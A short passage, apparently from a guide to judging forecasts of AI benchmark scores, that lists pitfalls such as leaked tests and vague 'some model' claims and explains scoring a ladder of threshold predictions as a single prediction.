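| The same test for every model | One leak or faulty answer key affects every row | Use several tests, including unpublished ones |
| "Some model will reach 80%" | One strong release hides every disappointing one | Name the developer or the eligible model |

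The series of threshold predictions is the easiest to mistake for a large record. All three predictions are hits if the score is 72% and misses if it is 48%. The forecaster would have learned more from a single prediction of 74%, with an interval from 66% to 82%.

Once a forecaster has published a ladder of thresholds, an analyst can't turn it into a numerical prediction. But the analyst can score the whole ladder as one prediction, using the share of thresholds that the forecaster got right. Getting two of three thresholds right would then count as two-thirds of a hit on one prediction, instead of two hits and a miss.
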